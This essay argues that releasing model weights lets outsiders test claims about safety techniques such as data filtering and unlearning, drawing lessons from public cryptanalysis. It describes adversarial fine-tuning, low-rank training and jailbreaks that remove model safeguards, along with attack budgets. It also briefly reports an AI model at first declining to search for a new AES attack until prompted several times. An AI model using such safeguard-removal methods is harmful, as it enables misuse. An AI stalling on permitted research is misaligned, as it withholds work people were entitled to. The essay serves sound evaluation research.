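# Releasing model weights to back claims about AI safety techniques

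## What it means to back a safety claim with released weights

Some researchers who claim that a technique makes a language model safer publish the treated model so that anyone can attack it. In August 2025 a team from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford did this with models trained on text from which they had removed documents on biological threats. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that the models lacked the knowledge, and that up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject did not raise them to the level of an ordinary model. In a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI invited others to stress-test the models. In October 2026 an outside group disputed the result with a test they could run only because they had the model files. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information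 Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rescaled some of the filtered model's internal numbers in a way that left its answers unchanged. Within 293 steps of training, the rescaled model learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did. They limit that conclusion to their own runs and budget.

### Weights, checkpoints and training

A language model is a network of simple connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion weights. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one stage of training. When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download, run and modify it. With closed weights,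 the developer keeps the file and runs the model as a hosted service, where users send text to the developer's computers and get text back.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more for leading models, and it gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training then turns the model into something useful, such as an assistant that follows instructions. Developers usually also train it to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. A developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge can therefore remove the relevant documents before pretraining (data filtering) or try to remove the knowledge afterwards (unlearning).

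Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to install safeguards. Attackers use the same process to remove them, and when they do it is called adversarial fine-tuning. It proceeds in steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number for how wrong the model's predictions are) and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

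new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. If it is too small, the attack barely changes the model, and if it is too large, the model stops producing sensible text. A claim that a model survived some number of steps therefore means little without the learning rate and batch size. In the heaviest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, each step used a batch of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens, at a learning rate of 0.00002. The whole run covered 305 million tokens in a little over 9,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Figures like these make up the attack budget, which is the training steps, data, computing power and attempts that an attacker is assumed to have.

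Full-parameter fine-tuning changes every weight, while low-rank training (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction to it needs only two blocks of 4,096 by 8, or about 65,000 numbers in all. Training so few numbers makes attacks cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early demonstration in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's 2023 model, for less than $200 of computing.

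### Three kinds of claim

A developer may claim that a model *refuses* requests, such as for help with a weapon. The model may still contain the knowledge, and a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguard without changing the weights, may bring it out. A stronger claim is that the model *lacks the knowledge*. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help someone make one even if it never refuses. Finally, a developer may claim that either safeguard *survives modification*, so that someone who retrains the model within a stated budget still does not get the help.

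A model that displays no dangerous knowledge may still contain it, and a model that contains none may still acquire it quickly. Rosati and colleagues give a toy model for each case. In the first, the model is a single number that starts at zero. One "harmful" training example pushes it slightly towards +1 or −1, and every later "safe" example shrinks it back towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and fifty safe examples, the number ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The model then behaves almost exactly like one that never saw the harmful example, but the number's sign still reveals which way that example pushed it. The second is a simple linear model whose internal output carries no information about the dangerous answers, yet it learns them in a single step of fine-tuning. These mathematical examples don't establish how often real language models behave in either way, but they show that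 what a model displays, what it contains and how quickly it can learn need separate tests.

The *Deep Ignorance* result has been stated in stronger and weaker forms. EleutherAI wrote that all the models' scores improved under attack, that the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one, and that nobody should expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, a co-author said that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", which goes beyond what the experiment showed. Whether an attack refutes the work depends on which of these two statements it is judged against.

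### WMDP, the usual measure of dangerous knowledge

Testing whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge requires asking it about dangerous subjects, but publishing those questions with their answers would itself be hazardous. Most research on unlearning and filtering avoids this problem by using WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with the company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and many universities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it cost over $200,000. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) breaks down as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

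Each question covers a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the knowledge that would really help an attacker. One of the biology questions, for instance, asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which any gene therapist would know. The hope is that a model that has lost this surrounding knowledge has lost the dangerous knowledge too. Li and colleagues could check this because they had removed 122 biology questions from the public set as too sensitive. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on these private questions before and after unlearning, and both times its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

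Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Papers call this chance level, and it is the baseline for every WMDP score. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, Zephyr-7B's biology score of 63.7% before unlearning implies that it could answer about half the questions without guessing, and its score of 31.2% afterwards implies about 8%. Random guessing on 1,273 questions would score within about 2.5 points of 25% about 95% of the time, so luck alone would not explain the score after unlearning.

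The formula assumes that a model guesses at random when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but models do better than that. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. A model can therefore score well above chance through test-taking habits, without any knowledge of virology, and an attack that seems to restore knowledge may have restored only those habits. For this reason, they also used a reduced set of 868 questions that excluded every item three other models could answer from the options alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a model with a high score may have learned the facts but still be unable to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires.

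### What a hosted service can test

Anyone with an account can test whether a hosted model refuses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this output-only access as the necessary minimum for an audit, because the auditor can choose the inputs and observe what the system would do in practice. A single successful jailbreak refutes the claim that the model refuses, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because a hosted product usually has filters around the model and the tester may not know whether the filter or the model stopped the request. The difference matters once the weights are public, since users can then run the model without the filters. Access to weights also permits stronger attacks on the model, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

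If a hosted model answers questions well, that disproves a claim that it lacks the relevant knowledge, but poor answers don't prove the claim, because the model may have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Li and colleagues raised this possibility about their own unlearned models, and looked for leftover knowledge by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, which requires the weights. Another approach is to retrain the model and see how quickly the knowledge returns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) did this with models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Models treated with RMU, Li and colleagues' unlearning method, recovered the knowledge almost at once. At the largest size, models trained with the dangerous tokens removed from the start needed 13 times as much text as the RMU models. This suggests that unlearning had hidden much of the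 knowledge, while filtering had kept it out. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling result calls for some caution, because it shows that the speed of relearning also depends on the numerical form in which a model is stored.

For most purposes, testing whether a safeguard survives modification requires the weights. A partial exception is that some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the hosted service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that Zhan and colleagues stripped the protections from a closed model this way. But the company decides which training methods to offer, can inspect the data and can close the account, so a safeguard that holds there has been tested only against a restricted attacker. Someone with a downloaded copy has none of these restrictions. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)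 holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

Developers can run such attacks themselves, and many do, but their results tend to look better than other people's. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while in outside tests the best defences have held for only several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because ten thousand examples take only 625 steps at 16 examples a step. Still, a developer who tests their own defence also chooses the attacks, and may stop looking for stronger ones once the defence holds.

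### Release as a costly signal

Published weights let outsiders check a claim, and the decision to publish them is itself evidence, even before anyone has run an attack. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that would lose the sender political standing, reputation or money if they failed to make good on it. Its examples concern governments and companies signalling their intentions, but the idea also applies to technical claims. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* connects this kind of signalling with arms-control verification and outside audits of AI developers.

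Such a signal is informative because dishonest senders run a greater risk of public refutation than honest ones. Training and hosting a model costs the same whether its safeguard is good or bad, so an observer learns little from the expense. Suppose that a developer gains *B* if the released model withstands attack and loses *C* if someone breaks it, and privately puts the chance of a break at *p*. Release is worth it when (1 − *p*)*B* exceeds *pC*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*). If a refutation hurts four times as much as a success helps, only a developer who thinks a break is less than 20% likely will publish, so an observer can infer that much confidence from the release. The developer also can't undo the release later, because copies of the weights stay in circulation, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues stress. By contrast, a company that finds a fault in a hosted model can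 patch or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

The inference depends on its assumptions about *C* and *p*. *C* is close to zero if nobody attacks the model, or if the claim is so vague that no attack could count against it. *p* is the developer's own estimate, so a team misled by its own weak tests will publish the weights as readily as one with a sound technique. Release therefore discourages bluffing much more than it discourages honest error, which is found only when others attack the model.

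A developer's silence is even harder to interpret. The developer may hold back a model because the safeguard is weak, or for other reasons, such as the risk of misuse if the safeguard fails. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. We therefore need to ask whether releasing weights makes claims about safety techniques more reliable and, if it does, why so many developers withhold them.

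## What cryptography teaches about testing by public attack

Cryptographers have long faced a similar problem. A cipher's designer can rarely prove that nobody will break it, and failing to break it themselves is weak evidence that it's secure, because someone else may think of an attack they missed. So cryptographers usually publish the whole design and let anyone attack it. Researchers who release safeguarded models are borrowing this practice, so we should ask how well it has worked for ciphers and how much of it carries over to models.

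### Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher has a system, the general method of scrambling a message, and a key, a short secret that picks out one particular scrambling. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant keeping the tables, code books and machines secret. The key stays secret, and his third requirement is that the correspondents can change it whenever they like. He reasoned that if many people hold a secret system, any battle one of them fights in may expose it.

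Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught German in Paris, was also alarmed by confidence in untested ciphers. French scholars were recommending ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, which he blamed partly on a lack of serious work on codebreaking. He writes that during the Russo-Turkish war, an encrypted dispatch reached the war ministry while the official who handled codes was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

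Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the principle a standard assumption in 1949. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption pessimistic and hence safe, and realistic in the long run, since the enemy will probably discover the system.

A designer could make Shannon's assumption and still keep the design secret. But publishing it lets people with no stake in the cipher look for flaws, which provides evidence about its security. If that security doesn't depend on hiding the design, publishing it does little harm.

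### The AES competition

NIST, the US standards institute, used public attack to choose a successor to DES, the American cipher standard of the 1970s. It called for candidates in 1997 and accepted fifteen in August 1998, all with public specifications. Cryptographers found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's candidate, at the conference where its designers presented it, and others soon published attacks on LOKI97, FROG and DEAL. A year later NIST cut the field to five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Nobody broke any of these in the second round, so NIST compared their safety margins and their speed on different kinds of hardware. Serpent had a wider margin than Rijndael but was slower in software. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES.

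Cryptographers can measure a cipher's safety margin. AES with a 128-bit key repeats the same scrambling operation for ten rounds, and attackers test how close they can get to the full cipher by working on versions with fewer rounds. NIST's report on its choice in 2000 recorded attacks on seven rounds, and no attack on more than seven is yet much faster than trying every key. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a seven-round attack, found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attacker would still need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages and then about 2^89 cipher operations, and Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) judges neither remotely practical. So besides knowing that nobody has broken AES, its users know how far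 attackers have got, what the best attacks would require and how slowly those attacks have improved.

### SIKE: eleven years of scrutiny and an hour of computing

In December 2016 NIST began a similar process for encryption that would resist quantum computers. According to *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025), NIST ranked security above speed and size, and each team had to summarise the known attacks on its own scheme and estimate how much computation each attack would take. In July 2022, after three rounds of public comment, NIST chose its first algorithms and sent four other candidates to a fourth round. One of the four was SIKE, which was based on SIDH, a scheme David Jao and Luca De Feo had published in 2011.

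In SIDH, two people start from the same elliptic curve, an equation whose solutions can be added together, and each follows a secret path to a different curve. Each then publishes the curve they reach and the positions on it to which the path carried two agreed points. The best general attack took about as many steps as the fourth root of a public prime number. SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed for real use, uses a 434-bit prime, so the attack would have needed about 2^108 steps.

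Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, found a way to check a guess about a small part of the path. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before the scheme existed. A correct guess leads to a product of two elliptic curves, a rare mathematical object that a wrong guess almost never produces. An attacker can therefore recover the key a digit or two at a time. The secret in SIKEp434 has 137 digits in base 3, and Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, estimates that finding them all takes only about 300 checks.

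The attack became public on 30 July 2022, 25 days after SIKE had entered the fourth round. It took 62 minutes on SIKEp434 and 20 hours 37 minutes on the largest version, according to the first timings, which Doge Protocol (2022) relayed in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a thread on NIST's public mailing list. Both runs used a single core of an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, according to Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*. The E5-2630v2 is a server processor from 2013. The attack broke a smaller version, for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize, in about six minutes. By the time Castryck and Decru published the final paper, they had cut the time for SIKEp434 to about ten minutes.

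Jao accepted the result on the mailing list fifteen minutes after the first post. He mentioned a possible repair but warned that it needed more analysis. Eleven days later another cryptographer pointed to a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version too, and NIST eliminated SIKE.

SIKE had survived eleven years of study, but there had been warnings. Sutherland notes that the published points had "always been a concern", and Castryck and Decru list an earlier attack on some variants of the scheme. The theorem used to break it had been in print the whole time. Those eleven years showed that the people who looked had not found a break with the tools they knew.

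NIST has since become more cautious about long track records. Classic McEliece, another fourth-round candidate, builds on a scheme from 1978, and its supporters cite that scheme's long survival as evidence of security. Alagic and colleagues remain confident in Classic McEliece, but they write that recent progress in attacks somewhat weakens this argument. They also want standards that rest on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery cannot break them all.

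### Stronger attackers and unrecorded failures

Surviving past attacks is also weaker evidence of security when attackers suddenly become more capable. Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to round 3 of NIST’s additional digital signatures process* reports that NIST's ongoing second competition, for digital signatures, had forty candidates in the first round, fourteen in the second and nine in the third. HAWK was one of the nine that NIST announced in May 2026. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing at list prices. The person supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For HAWK-256, a small version, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) reports that HAWK's designers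 withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack appeared on NIST's mailing list.

Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, sees this as the evaluation process working, which is fair, since nobody had yet deployed HAWK. But two years of expert review had missed the flaw, and Cryptography Engineering notes that the attack only combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Better attackers can also test a published design long after a competition has stopped considering it. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes an error that AI models found in the published security proof of KINDI, a scheme that NIST had dropped in 2019. Released weights allow the same kind of late test, which let Rosati and colleagues challenge *Deep Ignorance* fourteen months after its publication.

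A cipher's reputation for strength can also discourage people from attacking it. In Anthropic's work on AES, Claude at first responded that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and the researcher had to prompt it several times to look for a new attack. Human researchers also consider a cipher's reputation when they choose targets. If no one has published a break, it may therefore be because many people tried and failed, or because few tried.

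The remedy is to record failed attacks too. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that a new group of 21 cryptographers has asked AI laboratories for records of which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them, and how much computing and research effort they spent on each. The same information about attacks on a released model would make it much easier to judge what it means that nobody has broken it.

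### Image classifiers and the return of Kerckhoffs

Machine-learning researchers took up this way of testing about a decade ago. In 2013 a group had shown that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier, a program that labels images, give the wrong label. Researchers then proposed many defences. Most attacks on them used the gradient, which also guides training, to work out which changes to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error. A defence could block these attacks by making the gradient useless, for example by adding a rounding step or randomness, while leaving the classifier just as easy to fool by other means.

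Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* how common this was. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient. The researchers broke six of those completely, reducing accuracy under attack to 9% or less, and one partially. They posted their results before the conference met. One of the two remaining defences was adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. The attacks did not refute its claims, so public attack also helped to identify an approach worth keeping.

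In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) then applied Kerckhoffs's principle, advising evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They also urged researchers to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all, although most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. They chose the defences for their teaching value, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. The seven out of nine from ICLR is closer to one, because it covers nearly all the defences of that type at a single conference. Both results suggest that developers' own attacks are usually too weak, even when the developers know about the problem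 and try to avoid it.

### How far the analogy holds

In one respect, Kerckhoffs's principle fits open-weight models better than it fits ciphers. Kerckhoffs had to assume that the enemy would capture the system, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Successful attacks on released models are also easy to check, because other people can repeat the training and measure the result. They resemble the HAWK attack, which runs from start to finish and recovers keys. Anthropic's AES attack is harder to check because nobody can run it in practice, and two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Designers of ciphers, image classifiers and language models have all overrated their own work, so there is a strong case for letting outsiders try to refute their claims.

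The comparison with cryptography becomes weaker when no attack succeeds, because a cipher has a secret key and a safeguarded model has none. The key separates the intended reader from an enemy who also knows the system. Shannon considers a system with only one possible key and concludes that it "has no secrecy", because the codebreaker has the same information as the intended reader. Someone who downloads a model is in the codebreaker's position, since the file contains everything in the developer's own copy. If unlearning has only hidden some knowledge, the file still contains everything needed to recover it.

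Data filtering partly escapes this objection, because no key is needed to protect information that isn't there. But an attacker can still teach the model the missing subject, so undoing the safeguard never has to take more work than teaching that subject to an ordinary model that lacks it. Breaking a cipher likewise never has to take more work than trying every key, but the cipher's designer can raise that limit almost at will. In AES, going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key squares the number of possible keys but only increases the number of rounds from ten to fourteen. Nobody has found a comparable way to make attacks on model safeguards astronomically harder with little extra work for the developer. The heaviest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took 17 hours on two processors, and ten times as much computation would take only about a week on the same two, or 17 hours on twenty.

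Ciphers are also easier to replace. SIKE and HAWK were both broken while they were still candidates, so their designers or NIST could drop them. Replacing a cipher already in use doesn't protect everything, because some data that spies collect today could still do damage if they decrypt it in ten years, as Martin (2026) points out in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. But its users can protect new messages with something else, whereas nobody can recall a published checkpoint. Cryptographers limit the damage from testing by publishing weakened versions as targets, such as the one with Microsoft's prize. Model developers can do something similar with small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and contests on language models also rely on public targets. However, it is difficult to draw conclusions about the full-sized system from such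 tests. The amount of computation the HAWK attack needs follows a formula that also covers larger keys, but no such formula predicts how a safeguard tested on a small model will perform on a large one.

Finally, cryptographers have a clearer standard for what counts as a break. Cryptographic schemes can also weaken by degrees, as HAWK did, but cryptographers measure the loss in a common unit, the number of operations an attack needs, and compare it with the security level the designers claimed. NIST defined five security categories for this purpose. An attacked model might score 35% or 50% on WMDP after some number of training steps, but researchers haven't agreed on the score at which a safeguard has failed. Training steps also vary in size, so they aren't a common unit.

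If a safeguard on an open model only delays attackers, it stops protecting once one capable attacker has restored the dangerous knowledge and shared the modified checkpoint, because everyone else can then use that checkpoint without repeating the work. Kerckhoffs made a similar point about ciphers in 1883, in reply to officers who thought a cipher need only hold for three or four hours because orders in wartime soon go out of date. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has worked out a key can immediately read every other message sent with it. A delay still has value if few people can remove the safeguard and they keep the result to themselves. To claim that value, a developer has to specify which attackers the safeguard should stop, how much they can spend, and what score would count as failure.

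## Stating a claim that outsiders can test and choosing what to publish

Few developers give these details. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. All but two had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, and 376 covered safety in some form. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings that no experiment could refute, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't explain how the developer had tested the model or under what conditions its safeguards failed.

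### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies a property, the attacker's access, the attack budget, a measure with a threshold, the general ability the model must keep, and the result that would refute the claim.

The claim may be that the model refuses requests, lacks certain knowledge, or keeps either property after being modified. The term "tamper-resistant" alone doesn't specify what the attacker is trying to restore.

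A claim has to specify the attacker's access, including what they can change and what they can supply. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the training method TAR, assumes an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights but considers only fine-tuning, not jailbreaks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a standard, because someone running their own copy can manipulate prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. A claim that a model lacks certain knowledge also has to specify whether the attacker can supply documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

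It's safest to state the attacker's budget in several units, since Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing and effort as competing options. The developer should also state how many attempts and what training text the attacker gets. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a lack of good text will limit attackers more than computing will, and that collecting such text could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

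A model that withstands the stated budget may still fail soon after it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates by continuing the same fine-tuning for longer. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model. Developers should therefore publish the score at many points along the attack, next to the same curve for an undefended model. *TamperTest* condenses such a curve into one number, the tamper resistance integral, which helps with comparisons but can hide whether a safeguard weakens steadily or holds for a while and then collapses.

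General ability matters because an attack can ruin a model while removing its safeguard. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% of its starting value. MMLU-Pro alone is a fair but imperfect guide to general ability. When its score fell by at least 10%, each of four other ability tests fell by at least that much in 79–89% of cases. The safeguard can also damage the model, so the developer should report the treated model's general scores next to the untreated model's.

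Finally, the developer should say in advance what would refute the claim. If the claim is that no attack within the budget works, one successful attack within that budget refutes it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, recommend such narrow claims and compare them to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

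### "Our model is tamper-resistant", rewritten

The claim below is an illustration. Most of its figures come from *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues did not make this claim or set these thresholds.

> This model lacks the biology knowledge that WMDP covers, and an attacker cannot restore it within the following limits. The attacker has the weights and may fine-tune all of them or train a low-rank correction, at any learning rate, but may not put reference documents in the prompt. They may train on the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology training set and make 20 attempts. Each attempt may run for up to 10,000 steps, with 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step, and the 20 attempts together may use up to 700 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor. After every attempt, the model will score below 38.5% on the 868 WMDP questions that are hard to guess, or below 40.3% on MMLU, a test of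 general knowledge. The claim is false if one attacked checkpoint reaches both scores and another group can reproduce the result.

The 38.5% threshold is halfway between the scores on EleutherAI's release page for one of the filtered models (34.0%) and for the unfiltered model (43.0%), so an attack refutes the claim if it restores half the difference. The gap is only nine points, and with 868 questions chance alone can move a score by about three points either way. A score of 39% would therefore refute the claim as written but would be weak evidence that the model had regained half the missing knowledge. A more knowledgeable unfiltered model would allow a clearer test, but O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until it passed 50% on the full set of biology questions.

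The MMLU limit of 40.3% is 90% of the filtered model's score of 44.8%. Chance level on MMLU is also 25%, so a drop to the limit removes more than a fifth of the model's score above chance. A 10% allowance therefore lets a weak model lose a larger share of its above-chance score than a strong one.

The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $200, so the full budget of 20 attempts would cost about $4,000.

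### What to publish

What outsiders can check depends on which files they have.

| Item | What an outsider can test with it | What stays untestable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated weights | Whether the safeguard survives attacks the developer never tried | Almost any claim about surviving modification |
| Untreated weights | How much of a difference comes from the safety technique | Whether an attack restored old knowledge or taught it as it would to any model |
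| Intermediate checkpoints | When in training the model gains or loses the knowledge | Whether the result depends on where the developer stopped |
| Training code | Whether the technique works again on another model or with another random seed | Whether the result comes from the technique or from one lucky run |
| Filtered-data list | What the filter missed and which harmless documents it removed | Whether the developer removed what they say they removed |
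| Attack code | Whether the developer's attacks had errors or poor settings | Why an attack failed: a strong safeguard or a weak attack |
| Evaluation questions | Whether scores hold up under other prompts and answer formats | Whether a low score reflects ignorance or the way the developer asked |
| Version history | Which checkpoint each published result describes | Whether a reported break applies to the current version |

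*Deep Ignorance* provides most of the items in the table. EleutherAI released 18 models, including the unfiltered baseline, and trained them with the same settings except for the filtering and any later safeguards. Each model from the main stage of pretraining comes with 101 checkpoints, and each model from the final stage comes with 11.

Training code can't replace weights when a technique is applied during pretraining. Training one of these models on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. At 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100, the training would take about 16,000 processor-hours, compared with 34 for the heaviest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. Many university groups could run the attack but not the training. Code is more useful for a technique applied after pretraining,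 such as TAR, whose developers recommend a single machine with eight large processors for models with about 8 billion weights.

The list of removed documents is the hardest item to publish, because documents that a developer removed as dangerous could also help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their list as a precaution, but published the filtering code, the share of documents removed and a description of the kinds removed. Outsiders can use the code to measure the filter's errors on their own documents. But the strong filter removed 8.4% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or some 35 million, and without the list nobody else can sample them to see how many were harmless.

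Publishing evaluation questions creates a smaller version of the same problem. An attacker who trains on the published questions can raise the score without restoring much knowledge. The developer can detect this by keeping some questions private, scoring submitted checkpoints on both sets, and looking for a much higher score on the published questions.

### Choosing a licence

A researcher needs permission to modify the model and publish the results. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues surveyed, 75 had no explicit licence, so a cautious university lawyer would have little basis for approving work on them. About 61% had permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for attack research.

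Other developers use licences that ban harmful uses. If such a licence also forbids disabling safeguards or generating harmful text, it may rule out the tests that the release was meant to invite. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), Stable Diffusion, an image generator, moved from a licence with use restrictions to an open one and back, and courts have not yet tested such restrictions. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that custom licences are hard for ordinary users to understand and for developers to enforce. A separate list of banned uses alongside a permissive licence doesn't solve the problem because, as Chae and colleagues argue, the licence has already granted the rights that the list is meant to remove.

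A permissive licence is usually better for a model released to test a safeguard. A use restriction may give a hosting site grounds to take down a harmful copy, but it mostly deters people who obey licences, the same people the developer wants as testers. Stating on the model card that attacks are welcome, as EleutherAI does, also helps. If a treated model is dangerous enough to need a restrictive licence, the developer can add an explicit exception for safety research or run the public test on a smaller model.

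### Correcting a release and receiving reports

In October 2024, two months after releasing TAR, its developers found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) posted a dated notice of the problem in their code repository, *tamper-resistance*, published a retrained model under a new name ending in "v2", and asked people to evaluate that one. The original stayed online, so Qi and colleagues could test both. They found that the new version had fixed one weakness but gave more garbled answers to harmless biology questions. If the developers had overwritten the old file, nobody could have made this comparison, and results already published for the first model would have described a model that no longer existed.

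A corrected checkpoint should get a new name and a dated note that lists the affected results. Publishing a checksum, a short code computed from the weights file, lets testers prove which version they attacked. If the old checkpoint turns out to be dangerous, the developer should take it down but keep its checksum and scores on record.

EleutherAI directs questions to a channel on its chat server and names a researcher to tag for a faster reply. That is enough for a small project, but a chat channel is a poor permanent record of who broke what. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports and agreed rules of engagement for researchers. Its workshop version also proposes coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers. Such a centre would be useful here because an attack that defeats a technique on one model may work on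 every model treated the same way. A report form could have a field for each part of the claim: the checkpoint, the attacker's access, the budget, the number of attempts, and the scores before and after.

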